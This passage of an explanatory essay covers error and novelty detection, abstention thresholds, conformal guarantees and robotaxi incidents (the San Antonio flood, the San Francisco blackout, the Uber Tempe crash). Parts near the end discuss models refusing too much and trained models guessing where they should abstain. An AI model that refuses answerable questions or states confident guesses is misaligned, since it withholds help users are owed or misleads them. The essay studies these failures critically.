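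Maximising F1 also weighs misses against false alarms in a ratio that few engineers would choose. For pixels, F1 is twice the number of obstacle pixels caught, divided by the number of obstacle pixels plus the number of flagged pixels. Flagging one more pixel that has probability q of being an obstacle adds 2q to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if q is more than half the current F1. If a detector's best F1 is 0.8, it reaches that score by flagging pixels that are more than 40% likely to be obstacles. That threshold is right if missing an obstacle pixel is 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the detector should flag any pixel that is more than about 0.1% likely to be an obstacle.

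Choosing the best threshold afterwards also hides how precisely a developer would have had to set it. Shoeb and colleagues warn that some methods work only in a narrow band of scores. For example, two detectors could both separate obstacles from road perfectly, with an AUROC of 100%, but one gives every road pixel 0.1 and every obstacle pixel 0.9, while the other gives them 0.500 and 0.502. If dirt on the lens raises every score by 0.01, the first detector still works with a threshold of 0.5, but the second, with a threshold of 0.501, flags the whole road. Stretching the second detector's scores over a wider range wouldn't help, because that would magnify the effect of the dirt too. Shoeb and colleagues suggest a measure called the maximal detection margin as a partial remedy.

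A small set of labelled objects gives only a rough threshold. If a developer lowers the threshold until the detector catches 19 of 20 test objects, its true detection rate for such objects may still be well below 95%. A detector with a true rate of 80% would catch at least 19 of 20 about 7% of the time. Using 95% as an estimate also assumes that the next hazard will resemble the 20 test objects.

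### A million prompts

The share of inputs that are novel matters as much as the detector's error rates. If a share π of inputs is novel, and the detector flags a share r of those and a share f of the familiar ones, the share of flags that are right is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Take a million prompts of which 1%, or 10,000, are novel.

| Novel prompts caught | False alarm rate | Novel prompts flagged | Familiar prompts flagged | Flags that are right |
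|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71.5% | 9,500 | 707,850 | 1% |
| 95% | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 95% | 0.08% | 9,500 | 792 | 92% |
| 28.5% | 5% | 2,850 | 49,500 | 5% |

With a false alarm rate of 71.5%, flagging prompts is hardly better than picking them at random. Even at a rate of 1%, about half the flags are wrong because familiar prompts outnumber novel ones by 99 to 1. The 0.08% rate is RbA's best result on the obstacle track, but it is measured per pixel, so it is only an optimistic example here.

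The 71.5% is the FPR95 that LeVine and colleagues report for the energy score on translated prompts, averaged over three languages. (The French figure in their appendix, 60.88%, is probably a misprint for 68.88%, which would reproduce the reported average and standard deviation.) Their paper doesn't state which class is positive, but Liu and colleagues, who proposed the score, treat the familiar class as positive. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy*, a later paper on images by LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2024), follows standard practice for its metrics and cites Liu and colleagues as an example of that practice.

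The familiar class is therefore probably the positive one in the reward model paper too. If so, the 71.5% is the share of novel prompts that the detector misses, and the last row of the table applies. The detector would catch only 28.5% of novel prompts, and about 5% of the prompts it flags would be novel. Whichever class is positive, the detector would be a poor basis for abstaining.

Catching 95% of harmful conversations at a false alarm rate of 1% is also demanding. At that rate, Feng and colleagues' Mahalanobis distance detector caught only 44.8% of them on average. If 1% of all conversations were harmful, about 31% of the conversations such a detector flagged would be harmful.

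Precision also depends on what share of prompts are novel. For the detector in the second row, it would fall from 49% to 9% if 0.1% of prompts were novel, and rise to 91% if 10% were. Developers seldom know this share, because measuring it requires deciding which prompts are novel.

#### From novel prompts to errors

Chow's rule depends on the fraction of flagged answers that would be wrong, which precision doesn't measure. Suppose the model answers 70% of novel prompts and 95% of familiar ones correctly. Of the 19,400 prompts flagged in the second row, it would then answer 2,850 novel ones and 495 familiar ones incorrectly, or 17% in all. Abstaining on all of them is worthwhile only if an error is more than 5.8 times as bad as an abstention.

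In the first row, 5.3% of the flagged answers would be wrong, compared with 5.25% of all answers, so abstaining on flagged prompts would be almost the same as abstaining on a random 72% of prompts.

These figures assume that the model does as well on false alarms as on other familiar prompts, which probably overestimates its performance on false alarms. In their image paper, LeVine and colleagues tested how well four detectors separated novel images from familiar ones. FPR95 ranged from 11% to 37% when the classifier had labelled the familiar images correctly, and from 39% to 85% when it had labelled them wrongly. Misclassified familiar images tend to get scores like those of novel images, so some false alarms for novelty are useful warnings of error.

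### Thresholds from familiar data

Developers usually have thousands of familiar examples and few novel ones, so many of them set the threshold from familiar data alone. Liu and colleagues do this by choosing a value that lets a high share of familiar inputs pass. To aim for a false alarm rate of 1%, a developer scores familiar inputs that the model didn't train on and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores.

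Conformal methods turn this into a guarantee. For n held-out scores and a permitted false alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 999 scores and α = 1%, k is 990. If a new familiar input comes from the same source as the 999, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000. It exceeds the threshold only if it is one of the ten highest, which has a probability of 1%. This holds for any distribution of scores. A rate of 1% requires at least 99 held-out inputs, because with fewer, k is larger than n and there is no kth score.

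The guarantee is an average over possible held-out sets. For one set of 999, the actual false alarm rate has a 95% chance of falling between about 0.5% and 1.7%. The guarantee is also an average over users. A detector that flags half of the familiar prompts in a rare dialect can still meet the overall target of 1% if those prompts make up 1% of familiar prompts and it flags 0.5% of the rest.

A conformal threshold also doesn't guarantee that novel inputs will be flagged. If the threshold is set to flag 1% of familiar inputs, a random score would flag only 1% of novel ones too. Even with better scores, the detection rate varies widely with the type of novelty. In Liu and colleagues' tests, with a threshold that passed 95% of familiar photographs, the energy score missed 8% of images from one set of scenes but 53% of pictures of textures.

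Conformal methods can also produce a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A system could act when the set has one answer and abstain when it has several. But the 90% applies to all inputs, including those on which the system abstains. Out of 1,000 inputs, about 100 sets may lack the right answer. If 500 sets have a single answer and all 100 failures are among them, the system is right only 80% of the time when it acts.

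#### When the data shift

All these guarantees require new inputs to come from the same source as the held-out ones. Suppose scores for familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 gives a false alarm rate of 1%. If rain raises the average score by 1, the rate rises to 9%, and if it raises the average by 2, the rate rises to 37%. The effect was more extreme in Feng and colleagues' tests, where the detector flagged nearly all of the harmless Swahili conversations.

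A fall in scores is harder to notice than a rise because the false alarm rate drops below 1%, which looks like an improvement. But more novel inputs may also fall below the threshold and be missed. Training a policy against a detector could lower its scores.

When a method outputs a set of answers, a shift in the data can break the guarantee that the set contains the right one without changing how often the system abstains. The crate on the road is an extreme case. None of the 19 Cityscapes labels is right for it, so no set of those labels can contain the right answer, regardless of the probability guaranteed for familiar images.

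Developers can collect new held-out data after a shift, or give more weight to old examples of the kinds of input that have become more common. Weighting works if the relation between inputs and correct answers hasn't changed and the developer can estimate how common each kind of input now is. It can't help with a kind of input that has no examples in the held-out set.

Updating the threshold automatically risks hiding a rise in novel prompts. If a system resets the threshold every week so that it flags 1% of all prompts, it will still flag 1% when the share of novel prompts rises from 1% to 5%. With a fixed threshold, a jump from 100 flags per 10,000 prompts to 900 would at least show that something had changed. A person would then have to check whether users were asking new things or familiar prompts were getting higher scores.

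### The threshold that training gives a model

A language model that can answer "I don't know" has a threshold for abstaining, even if no developer set one. Training that rewards only correct answers pushes this threshold towards zero, just as tests that don't penalise errors favour guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that such tests keep models guessing because developers compete for high scores on them. They want the popular tests to penalise errors, because adding a few separate tests for hallucination wouldn't change that incentive.

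Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A detector that compared several answers would probably have caught this. The researchers also estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Facts like these follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out, so it has to remember them, guess or abstain.

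Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from an independent testing firm, measures how often current models guess. Its hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, 20 wrong and leaves 20 unanswered, its rate is 50%. The rates for GPT-6.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

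| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

These large differences between leading models suggest that a low threshold results from how developers train a model, not from high ability. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on the test, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, which corresponds to t = 0.5.

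Together, the net scores and hallucination rates show roughly how each model got its result. The last two rows show what the same answers would have scored under other penalties.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 65% | 59% |
| Wrong | 17% | 5% |
| Partial or no answer | 17% | 37% |
| Net score, penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | 48 | 54 |
| Score with no penalty (t = 0) | 65 | 59 |
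| Score with penalty 9 (t = 0.9) | −91 | 18 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gives more right answers, so it is the better choice for someone who wants a best guess and can check it. Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher once the penalty exceeds about 0.5, equivalent to a threshold of about 35%. At a penalty of 9, abstaining on every question would score 0, while Claude Opus 5.5 scores −91.

The hallucination rate is an indirect measure of a model's threshold. A model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%. A confident mistake counts the same as a wild guess, so some of GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% may be errors that would pass even a strict threshold. Models that know more also leave a different, probably harder, set of questions unanswered. Memorised test questions are a smaller concern, because Artificial Analysis found that the net scores of 86 models differed by only 0.2 points on average between public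 and private questions.

A low threshold inside the model can suit developers who have a good confidence score. They can let the model answer everything and discard answers that score below a cutoff chosen for their product, perhaps 50% for a quiz and 99.5% for medical doses. They can't recover an answer that a more cautious model withheld. But people who use the model without such a filter see all its guesses.

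The alternative is to state the threshold, t, in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues propose. They call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers when its chance of being right exceeds t and abstains otherwise. To check this, a developer could ask the same questions with t set to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and compare the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. At t = 0.9, more than 90% of the answers given should be right. A model could pass this check by answering only the easiest questions, so the developer should also check that it answers more questions as t falls. Kalai and colleagues didn't run this test on existing models.

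## What the system does after a flag

A flag prevents harm only if the system then does something better than what it was about to do. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten robotaxi trips in a storm meet impassable water, that driving into it causes 100 units of harm, and that stopping causes 1. Without a detector, the total harm is 1,000. If a perfect detector only makes the car slow down, and slowing down reduces the damage by a tenth, the total is still 900. If a poor detector misses half the floods and raises 20 false alarms, but makes the car stop at every flag, the total is 525.

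### What a driverless car can do

The mildest response is to slow down. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to about a quarter and gives the cameras more time, which helps if a closer look can resolve the uncertainty.

A car can also stop in what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable state with a low risk of a crash. Senator Edward J. Markey's office reports in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which covers seven companies, that cars typically reach this state by pulling off to the side of the road. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the definition needs a minimum standard. He thinks a system that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't arguably belongs in a lower class of automation, in which a person has to be ready to take over.

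Regulators have been working on the same problem. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems in June 2026. Drafting papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs include guidance on when a vehicle disrupts traffic unreasonably.

A car that is unsure what to do can ask a person. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, uses remote agents who answer specific requests from its cars but don't drive them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43 vehicles.

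The last option is to narrow the operational design domain in advance, so the car never meets the situation. This is also abstention, but the system declines a whole trip instead of a single manoeuvre.

### A flood that the car detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached flood water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, states that the car detected potentially impassable water and continued at reduced speed. The Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio, where the flood swept the car into a creek.

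A more sensitive detector wouldn't have helped unless its flag made the car stop. Slowing down makes sense for an object the car can't yet identify, but water that is too deep to cross at 40 mph is usually too deep at 15. The recall report leaves the cause field blank, so it's unclear whether the software classified the water as probably shallow or had no rule for stopping. The defect is limited to faster roads, where a sudden stop also risks a rear-end collision.

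The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, Waymo applied an interim remedy that changed where and when the cars could drive, but not how they responded to water. Weather controls and new maps kept the cars out of more of the conditions in which a fast road might flood. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo used the same kind of remedy in November, when it removed freeway trips.

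Keeping cars off the road in bad weather requires a forecast, and forecasts can also miss a hazard without any sign that they have. On 20 May more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta, and Waymo told AJC that the streets flooded before a flash flood advisory came out. One passenger's 20-minute trip took two and a half hours because her car got stuck three times. An empty car drove onto a flooded road during that day's storms, and Waymo then halted service in five cities, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

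In November a Waymo car in San Francisco made the opposite mistake when it stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). A passenger elsewhere in the city said his car had pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half. Even "stop for floods" is too crude a rule, because the San Antonio car needed to stop before the water but the Oak Street car needed to get out of the lane.

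Waymo suspended service for the rest of that day. Four days later, the city's mayor announced that the company had agreed to pause service before a forecast storm (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). A citywide pause avoids both mistakes, but it cancels every trip that would have gone well.

### A power cut that produced thousands of dark signals

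On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to cross, then wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, the first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed, leaving some cars standing at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

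Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that met the commission's definition. To count, a car had to be unable to proceed without outside help for at least two minutes. The total includes stops unrelated to dark signals, such as some caused by heavy traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

A summary of a city hearing from San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) lists 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with the remaining 4%. Its figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis is probably a count of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut.

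Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the robotaxis' problems during the power outage looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the road safety regulator, said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that California "loses power all the time". A single dark traffic light was not new to the cars, but the number of simultaneous requests overwhelmed the system.

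#### A small queue calculation

In a hypothetical fleet, ten agents each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. The cars normally send ten a minute. If their requests are independent, more than 20 will arrive in only about one minute in 600, and the agents will soon catch up. But if a power cut raises the rate to 26 a minute, the queue will grow by six requests every minute.

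| Minutes since the surge began | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 1.5 minutes |
| 15 | 90 | 4.5 minutes |
| 30 | 180 | 9 minutes |
| 60 | 360 | 18 minutes |

Staffing for twice the normal load is ample when flags are independent, but not when they share a cause. If the surge lasts an hour and requests then return to ten a minute, the agents need another 36 minutes to clear the queue.

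A real queue could grow more slowly, because a waiting car may send no new requests, or faster, because stopped cars block others. In pictures of the power cut, Smith noticed robotaxis blocking one another. He speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays grow beyond what a shortage of agents would cause.

In the example, 13 agents could just keep up with the requests. An alarm after five minutes would let the company suspend service with 30 cars waiting instead of 360. Halving the requests to 13 a minute would prevent the queue. Waymo has since introduced alerts for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. Marking a region gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests and, in the company's words, navigate "more decisively".

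Chow's rule gives one reason to do this. If crossing wrongly is 1,000 times as bad as waiting ten seconds for an agent, a car should cross without asking only when it is more than 99.9% likely to be right. If the wait at a busy junction grows to 18 minutes, and is 50 times as bad as the short one, the threshold falls to 95%. A threshold set for quiet days can therefore be too strict in an emergency.

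The change could also make the cars less careful at crowded junctions where other drivers are confused. Judging this would require knowing how often an agent's answer had changed what a car did. All seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey's office how often their remote staff help.

### When the person is wrong

Remote agents also make mistakes. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. There was no crash, and five other vehicles passed the bus. These preliminary findings come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a page by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator.

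The car was right to stop, but it then asked for help and followed an agent's wrong advice, which Waymo's cars are able to reject. The software also had its own trouble with school buses. A month earlier, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) had described cars that stopped for a bus and then set off too soon.

Human error can eliminate the benefit of a flag. In the earlier example of an agent with a 20-step task, asking an expert who is always right cut the failure rate from 33% to 18%. If the expert is wrong about 5% of the flagged steps, the failure rate is 26%. At 10%, it returns to 33%, because the agent's own error rate on those steps is also 10%. Asking a person helps only if they make fewer errors than the model on the flagged inputs, and those inputs may be hard for people too.

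### Responses for a language model

A language model can decline, hedge, ask the user a question, search for information, or pass the prompt to a stronger model or a person. Which of these helps depends on the reason for the flag.

| Reason for the flag | Example | Response that fits |
|---|---|---|
| A fact is missing | A prednisone dose for a dog of unknown weight | Ask for the weight |
| The answer may have changed | "Who is the prime minister?" | Search |
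| The premise is false | "Why did Sydney stop being Australia's capital?" | Correct the premise |
| The problem is too hard | A long legal or mathematical argument | Pass it to a stronger model or a specialist |
| The request is outside the product's purpose | Meal vouchers, for a flight-booking assistant | Decline and say who can help |

For both prompts and road scenes, a novelty or confidence score doesn't show why the input was flagged, so the system needs another step to choose a response.

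The survey by Wen and colleagues represents the decision as a number from 0 to 1, where 0 means answering, 1 means refusing, and values in between mean partial abstention. The system refuses completely if the question can't be answered, if the model has no confidence in its response, or if the question or response conflicts with human values. A single number can express how firmly to decline, but a clarifying question, such as asking for the dog's weight, doesn't fit on a scale from answering to refusing.

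Hedging is often like slowing down before a flooded road but still driving into it. "I'm not sure, but try 100 mg" still suggests a dose, and the user may follow it. A hedge is more useful when the user can act on the warning, such as by checking a date before printing it. Searching can fix out-of-date knowledge, but it can't supply a fact that only the user has. Passing the prompt to a second model works if that model is better at such prompts, as it was when a stronger judge took over the pairs that a reward model was uncertain about.

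#### Can reviewers keep up?

In the earlier example of a million prompts, a detector with a false alarm rate of 1% flagged 19,400. If a person needs two minutes to check each one (an invented figure), the whole set takes about 647 hours. A service that receives a million prompts a day would need 81 reviewers working eight-hour days.

Flagged prompts can also have a common cause, such as a news event, a change to a popular product or the arrival of a new group of users. In Feng and colleagues' tests, one detector flagged nearly all harmless Swahili conversations. If a service using that detector began receiving 10,000 such conversations a day, reviewers would get about 9,800 extra flags and the service would need another 41 reviewers. Adding 20 harmless Swahili examples to the reference, as they did, would reduce the extra staff needed to about three. As with the blackout marker, giving the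 system information about the common cause would help far more than hiring reviewers.

A company could also copy Waymo's surge alerts and group similar flags, so that one person decides on each group. This would save time, but one wrong decision would affect every prompt in the group, whereas the school bus agent's mistake affected a single car.

### The cost of refusing too much

If the model declined all 19,400 flagged prompts, it would withhold about 16,100 right answers to avoid about 3,300 wrong ones. Users would see the refusals but not the errors they prevented.

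Fine-tuning a model to abstain can make it refuse needlessly. In one study that Wen and colleagues describe, models also lost some general abilities when fine-tuning changed all their parameters. Both problems were smaller with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead.

In another study from the survey, adding a small number of safety examples to the training data reduced harmful responses without weakening general abilities, but adding too many made the models overly defensive. Another remedy is preference training, which teaches the model to favour answering when it knows the answer and declining when it doesn't. This is closer to what an error detector should do, because it penalises needless refusals as well as wrong answers.

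A developer can't detect over-refusal with a test that contains only questions the model should decline, because a model that refuses everything gets full marks. The test also needs answerable questions that look similar, such as the prednisone question with the dog's weight included.

### Limiting a product to one subject

A product with a narrow purpose can have a stricter check than a written description of its scope. One such check is domain certification, which puts a mathematical limit on the probability of an off-topic response, whatever the prompt. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) work on this method in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*.

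Their work builds on a method named VALID. A general model L writes a response y to a prompt x. A smaller guide model G, trained only on text about the permitted subject, computes the probability of y without seeing the prompt. The system delivers the response if

log₂ [L(y | x) / G(y)] ≤ kN

where N is the number of tokens in the response and k is a threshold. Otherwise it tries again, and after T failed tries it abstains.

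The limit follows in two steps. Any response that passes must satisfy L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y). Each try produces y with probability L(y | x), so the probability that the system delivers y within T tries is at most

T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

The prompt x doesn't appear in this expression, so even a prompt designed to trick the general model can't push the probability above the limit.

Suppose a medical assistant uses k = 4 and a single try, and a response has 20 tokens. If the response is a cake recipe that the guide model gives a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰, the limit is 2⁸⁰ × 2⁻²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹²⁰, which is practically zero. If it is a medical answer with a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, the limit is 2²⁰, which doesn't restrict the answer because no probability can exceed 1.

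The certificate covers each exact wording separately. A recipe can be worded in an enormous number of ways, so the chance of producing some version of it could be much larger than the chance of producing any particular wording. The certificate also doesn't show that a permitted answer is true, so a fluent medical answer with the wrong dose could pass.

A guide model trained from scratch on little text may also model its own subject poorly. Zhang and colleagues instead start from a pretrained billion-parameter model. They fine-tune it on 20,000 medical questions with answers and 20,000 examples of other text, a form of outlier exposure. Two versions of their method, PRISM, rejected off-topic text better than VALID and gave tighter limits.

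They choose k to maximise the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which gives the two error rates equal weight. If 1% of a product's requests were off-topic, that choice would be right only if answering an off-topic request were 99 times as bad as refusing a medical question. A developer who cares more about avoiding needless refusals should choose a looser threshold, which also loosens the certificate.

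### Does a chatbot always have a safe default?

A car at 100 km/h can't safely stop just anywhere, while a chatbot can say "I don't know" at any moment. That reply does little harm when the user asks a quiz question, but it is much less safe when a parent writes that a toddler has just swallowed some of a grandparent's heart tablets.

Suppose a wrong answer to the parent does 200 units of harm and a bare refusal does 100, because it wastes time. Under Chow's rule, the model should then answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, which is a low standard for such a question. If the model can instead tell the parent to call the emergency services or a poison centre at once, and this does only 10 units of harm, the threshold for giving its own assessment rises to 95%. A good fallback lets the model be more cautious, and in an emergency the fallback has to include some advice.

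An agent can be in a worse position than a chatbot because the agent may already have changed something. Suppose an agent is moving a customer to a later flight and has cancelled the old booking when a detector flags the new airline's payment page. If the agent stops there, the customer has no flight. If it asks a person and the request waits 18 minutes in a queue, the last seat may be gone.

The developer can avoid much of this risk by reordering the steps. The agent could reserve the new seat first, ask for any approval it needs while the old booking is still valid, and cancel the old flight last. Drivers follow a similar rule when they stay out of a junction until there is room to leave it.

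## Failures that raise no alarm

These responses can begin only after a detector raises a flag. The clearest public record of a detector failing to do so concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers and brakes while a human driver supervises. FSD relies only on cameras, which glare, fog or dust can blind, so Tesla added software to detect a degraded view and warn the driver.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed nine crashes in reduced visibility, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system either didn't detect common conditions that impaired its view or didn't alert the driver until immediately before the crash. A late alert is of little use because a car at 100 km/h travels 42 metres in the 1.5 seconds a driver takes to react.

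Tesla introduced the degradation detector when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

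Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which the warning came late or not at all. In each, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. There may be more, because Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation, which covered about 2.4 million cars, to an engineering analysis (EA26002), a more detailed stage after which the agency can seek a recall. In the March document, the agency raises concerns about the warning system but doesn't conclude that it is defective.

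The nine crashes also can't show how often the detector fails. If it warns a driver in time and the driver takes over, there is usually no crash to report, so crash records contain mostly its failures. To estimate a miss rate, investigators would need to know how often glare or dust impaired the cameras across all trips.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars have lidar and radar as well as cameras, but in 2026 they repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that were closed for construction. The car in the San Antonio flood had detected the water and driven on, but the official filings only partly settle whether the cars in the closed lanes recognised the danger.

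The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. In the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six cars that drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April and says they "did not recognize" the signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributes this to software that put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo left the cause field blank in the version NHTSA received on 17 June and in the 2 July update.

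The new software addressed both explanations. It improved recognition of construction zones, raised their priority relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Slowing down doesn't help if the car never detects the zone. All the driverless vehicles had the software by 29 June.

Rivers reports that the cars then had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Waymo changed the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. If the dates are right, the last three incidents happened after that change. But Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates an incident with three cars near Burlingame to 5 November. This may be the event that Rivers dates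 to 9 November. If it is, and Potter's date is right, it happened before the change and can't be used to judge whether the change worked.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety", as ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports. To return, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect construction zones and respond to them safely. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets too.

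Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles according to Rivers. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Wilkins quotes a description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He attributes the quote to the DMV but links to the federal recall filing. The wording suggests a recognition problem, but it doesn't show whether the software missed the cones entirely or detected them and misjudged which lane they closed.

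### The Tempe crash

A car can also detect an object early and still fail to identify the danger. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 110 metres away, travelling at 44 mph, and hard braking would have stopped it in roughly 30 metres.

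| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Along the neighbouring lane, or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
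| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. It couldn't calculate the speed of a new object, so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. When the label stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Neither prediction placed Herzberg in the car's path until it was too late to avoid her. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

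The planner could have predicted the danger without classifying her. Suppose an object is 7 metres to the left of the car's path and, a second later, 5.6 metres from it. At that speed of 1.4 metres per second, it will reach the path in four more seconds, whether it is a bicycle, a person or something unknown. This calculation needs only recorded positions, which the software threw away.

The software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited one second before acting. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second, and the software did not warn the operator until the delay was over. The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone.

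The changing labels were a warning sign. A simple monitor could flag any nearby object whose label changes more than twice in two seconds. Similarly, a language model's answers to the same question are suspect if one names Canberra and the next names Sydney. Some label changes are harmless, such as when a distant van alternates between "car" and "truck", so the monitor would also need to consider where the object might go.

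Waymo's other recall of 19 November also involved something the car had just seen. A car followed a police officer's directions at a junction and was in a collision after something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

### Why the model and its detector fail together

For a failure to be silent, the model has to be wrong and the detector has to miss it:

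P(silent failure) = P(model wrong) × P(no flag | model wrong)

Developers can badly underestimate the second factor if they measure it only in ordinary conditions. Suppose a camera-based model encounters a stopped vehicle a million times, 1% of them in glare. In clear conditions, the model misses 0.1% of the vehicles, and a detector flags 95% of those misses. In glare, the model misses 20%, and the detector, which uses the same images, flags only 10% of those misses.

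| Conditions | Encounters | Missed vehicles | Missed without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 990,000 | 990 | 50 |
| Glare | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,990 | 1,850 |

A developer who tested the detector only in clear conditions would expect it to miss 5% of 2,990 failures, or about 150. It actually misses 12 times as many, because glare makes both the model and the detector worse. A camera-only car has few other ways to detect that its view is impaired. The Tesla crashes in which FSD failed to detect both the poor visibility and the vehicle ahead fit this pattern, though NHTSA's document doesn't explain how the degradation detector works.

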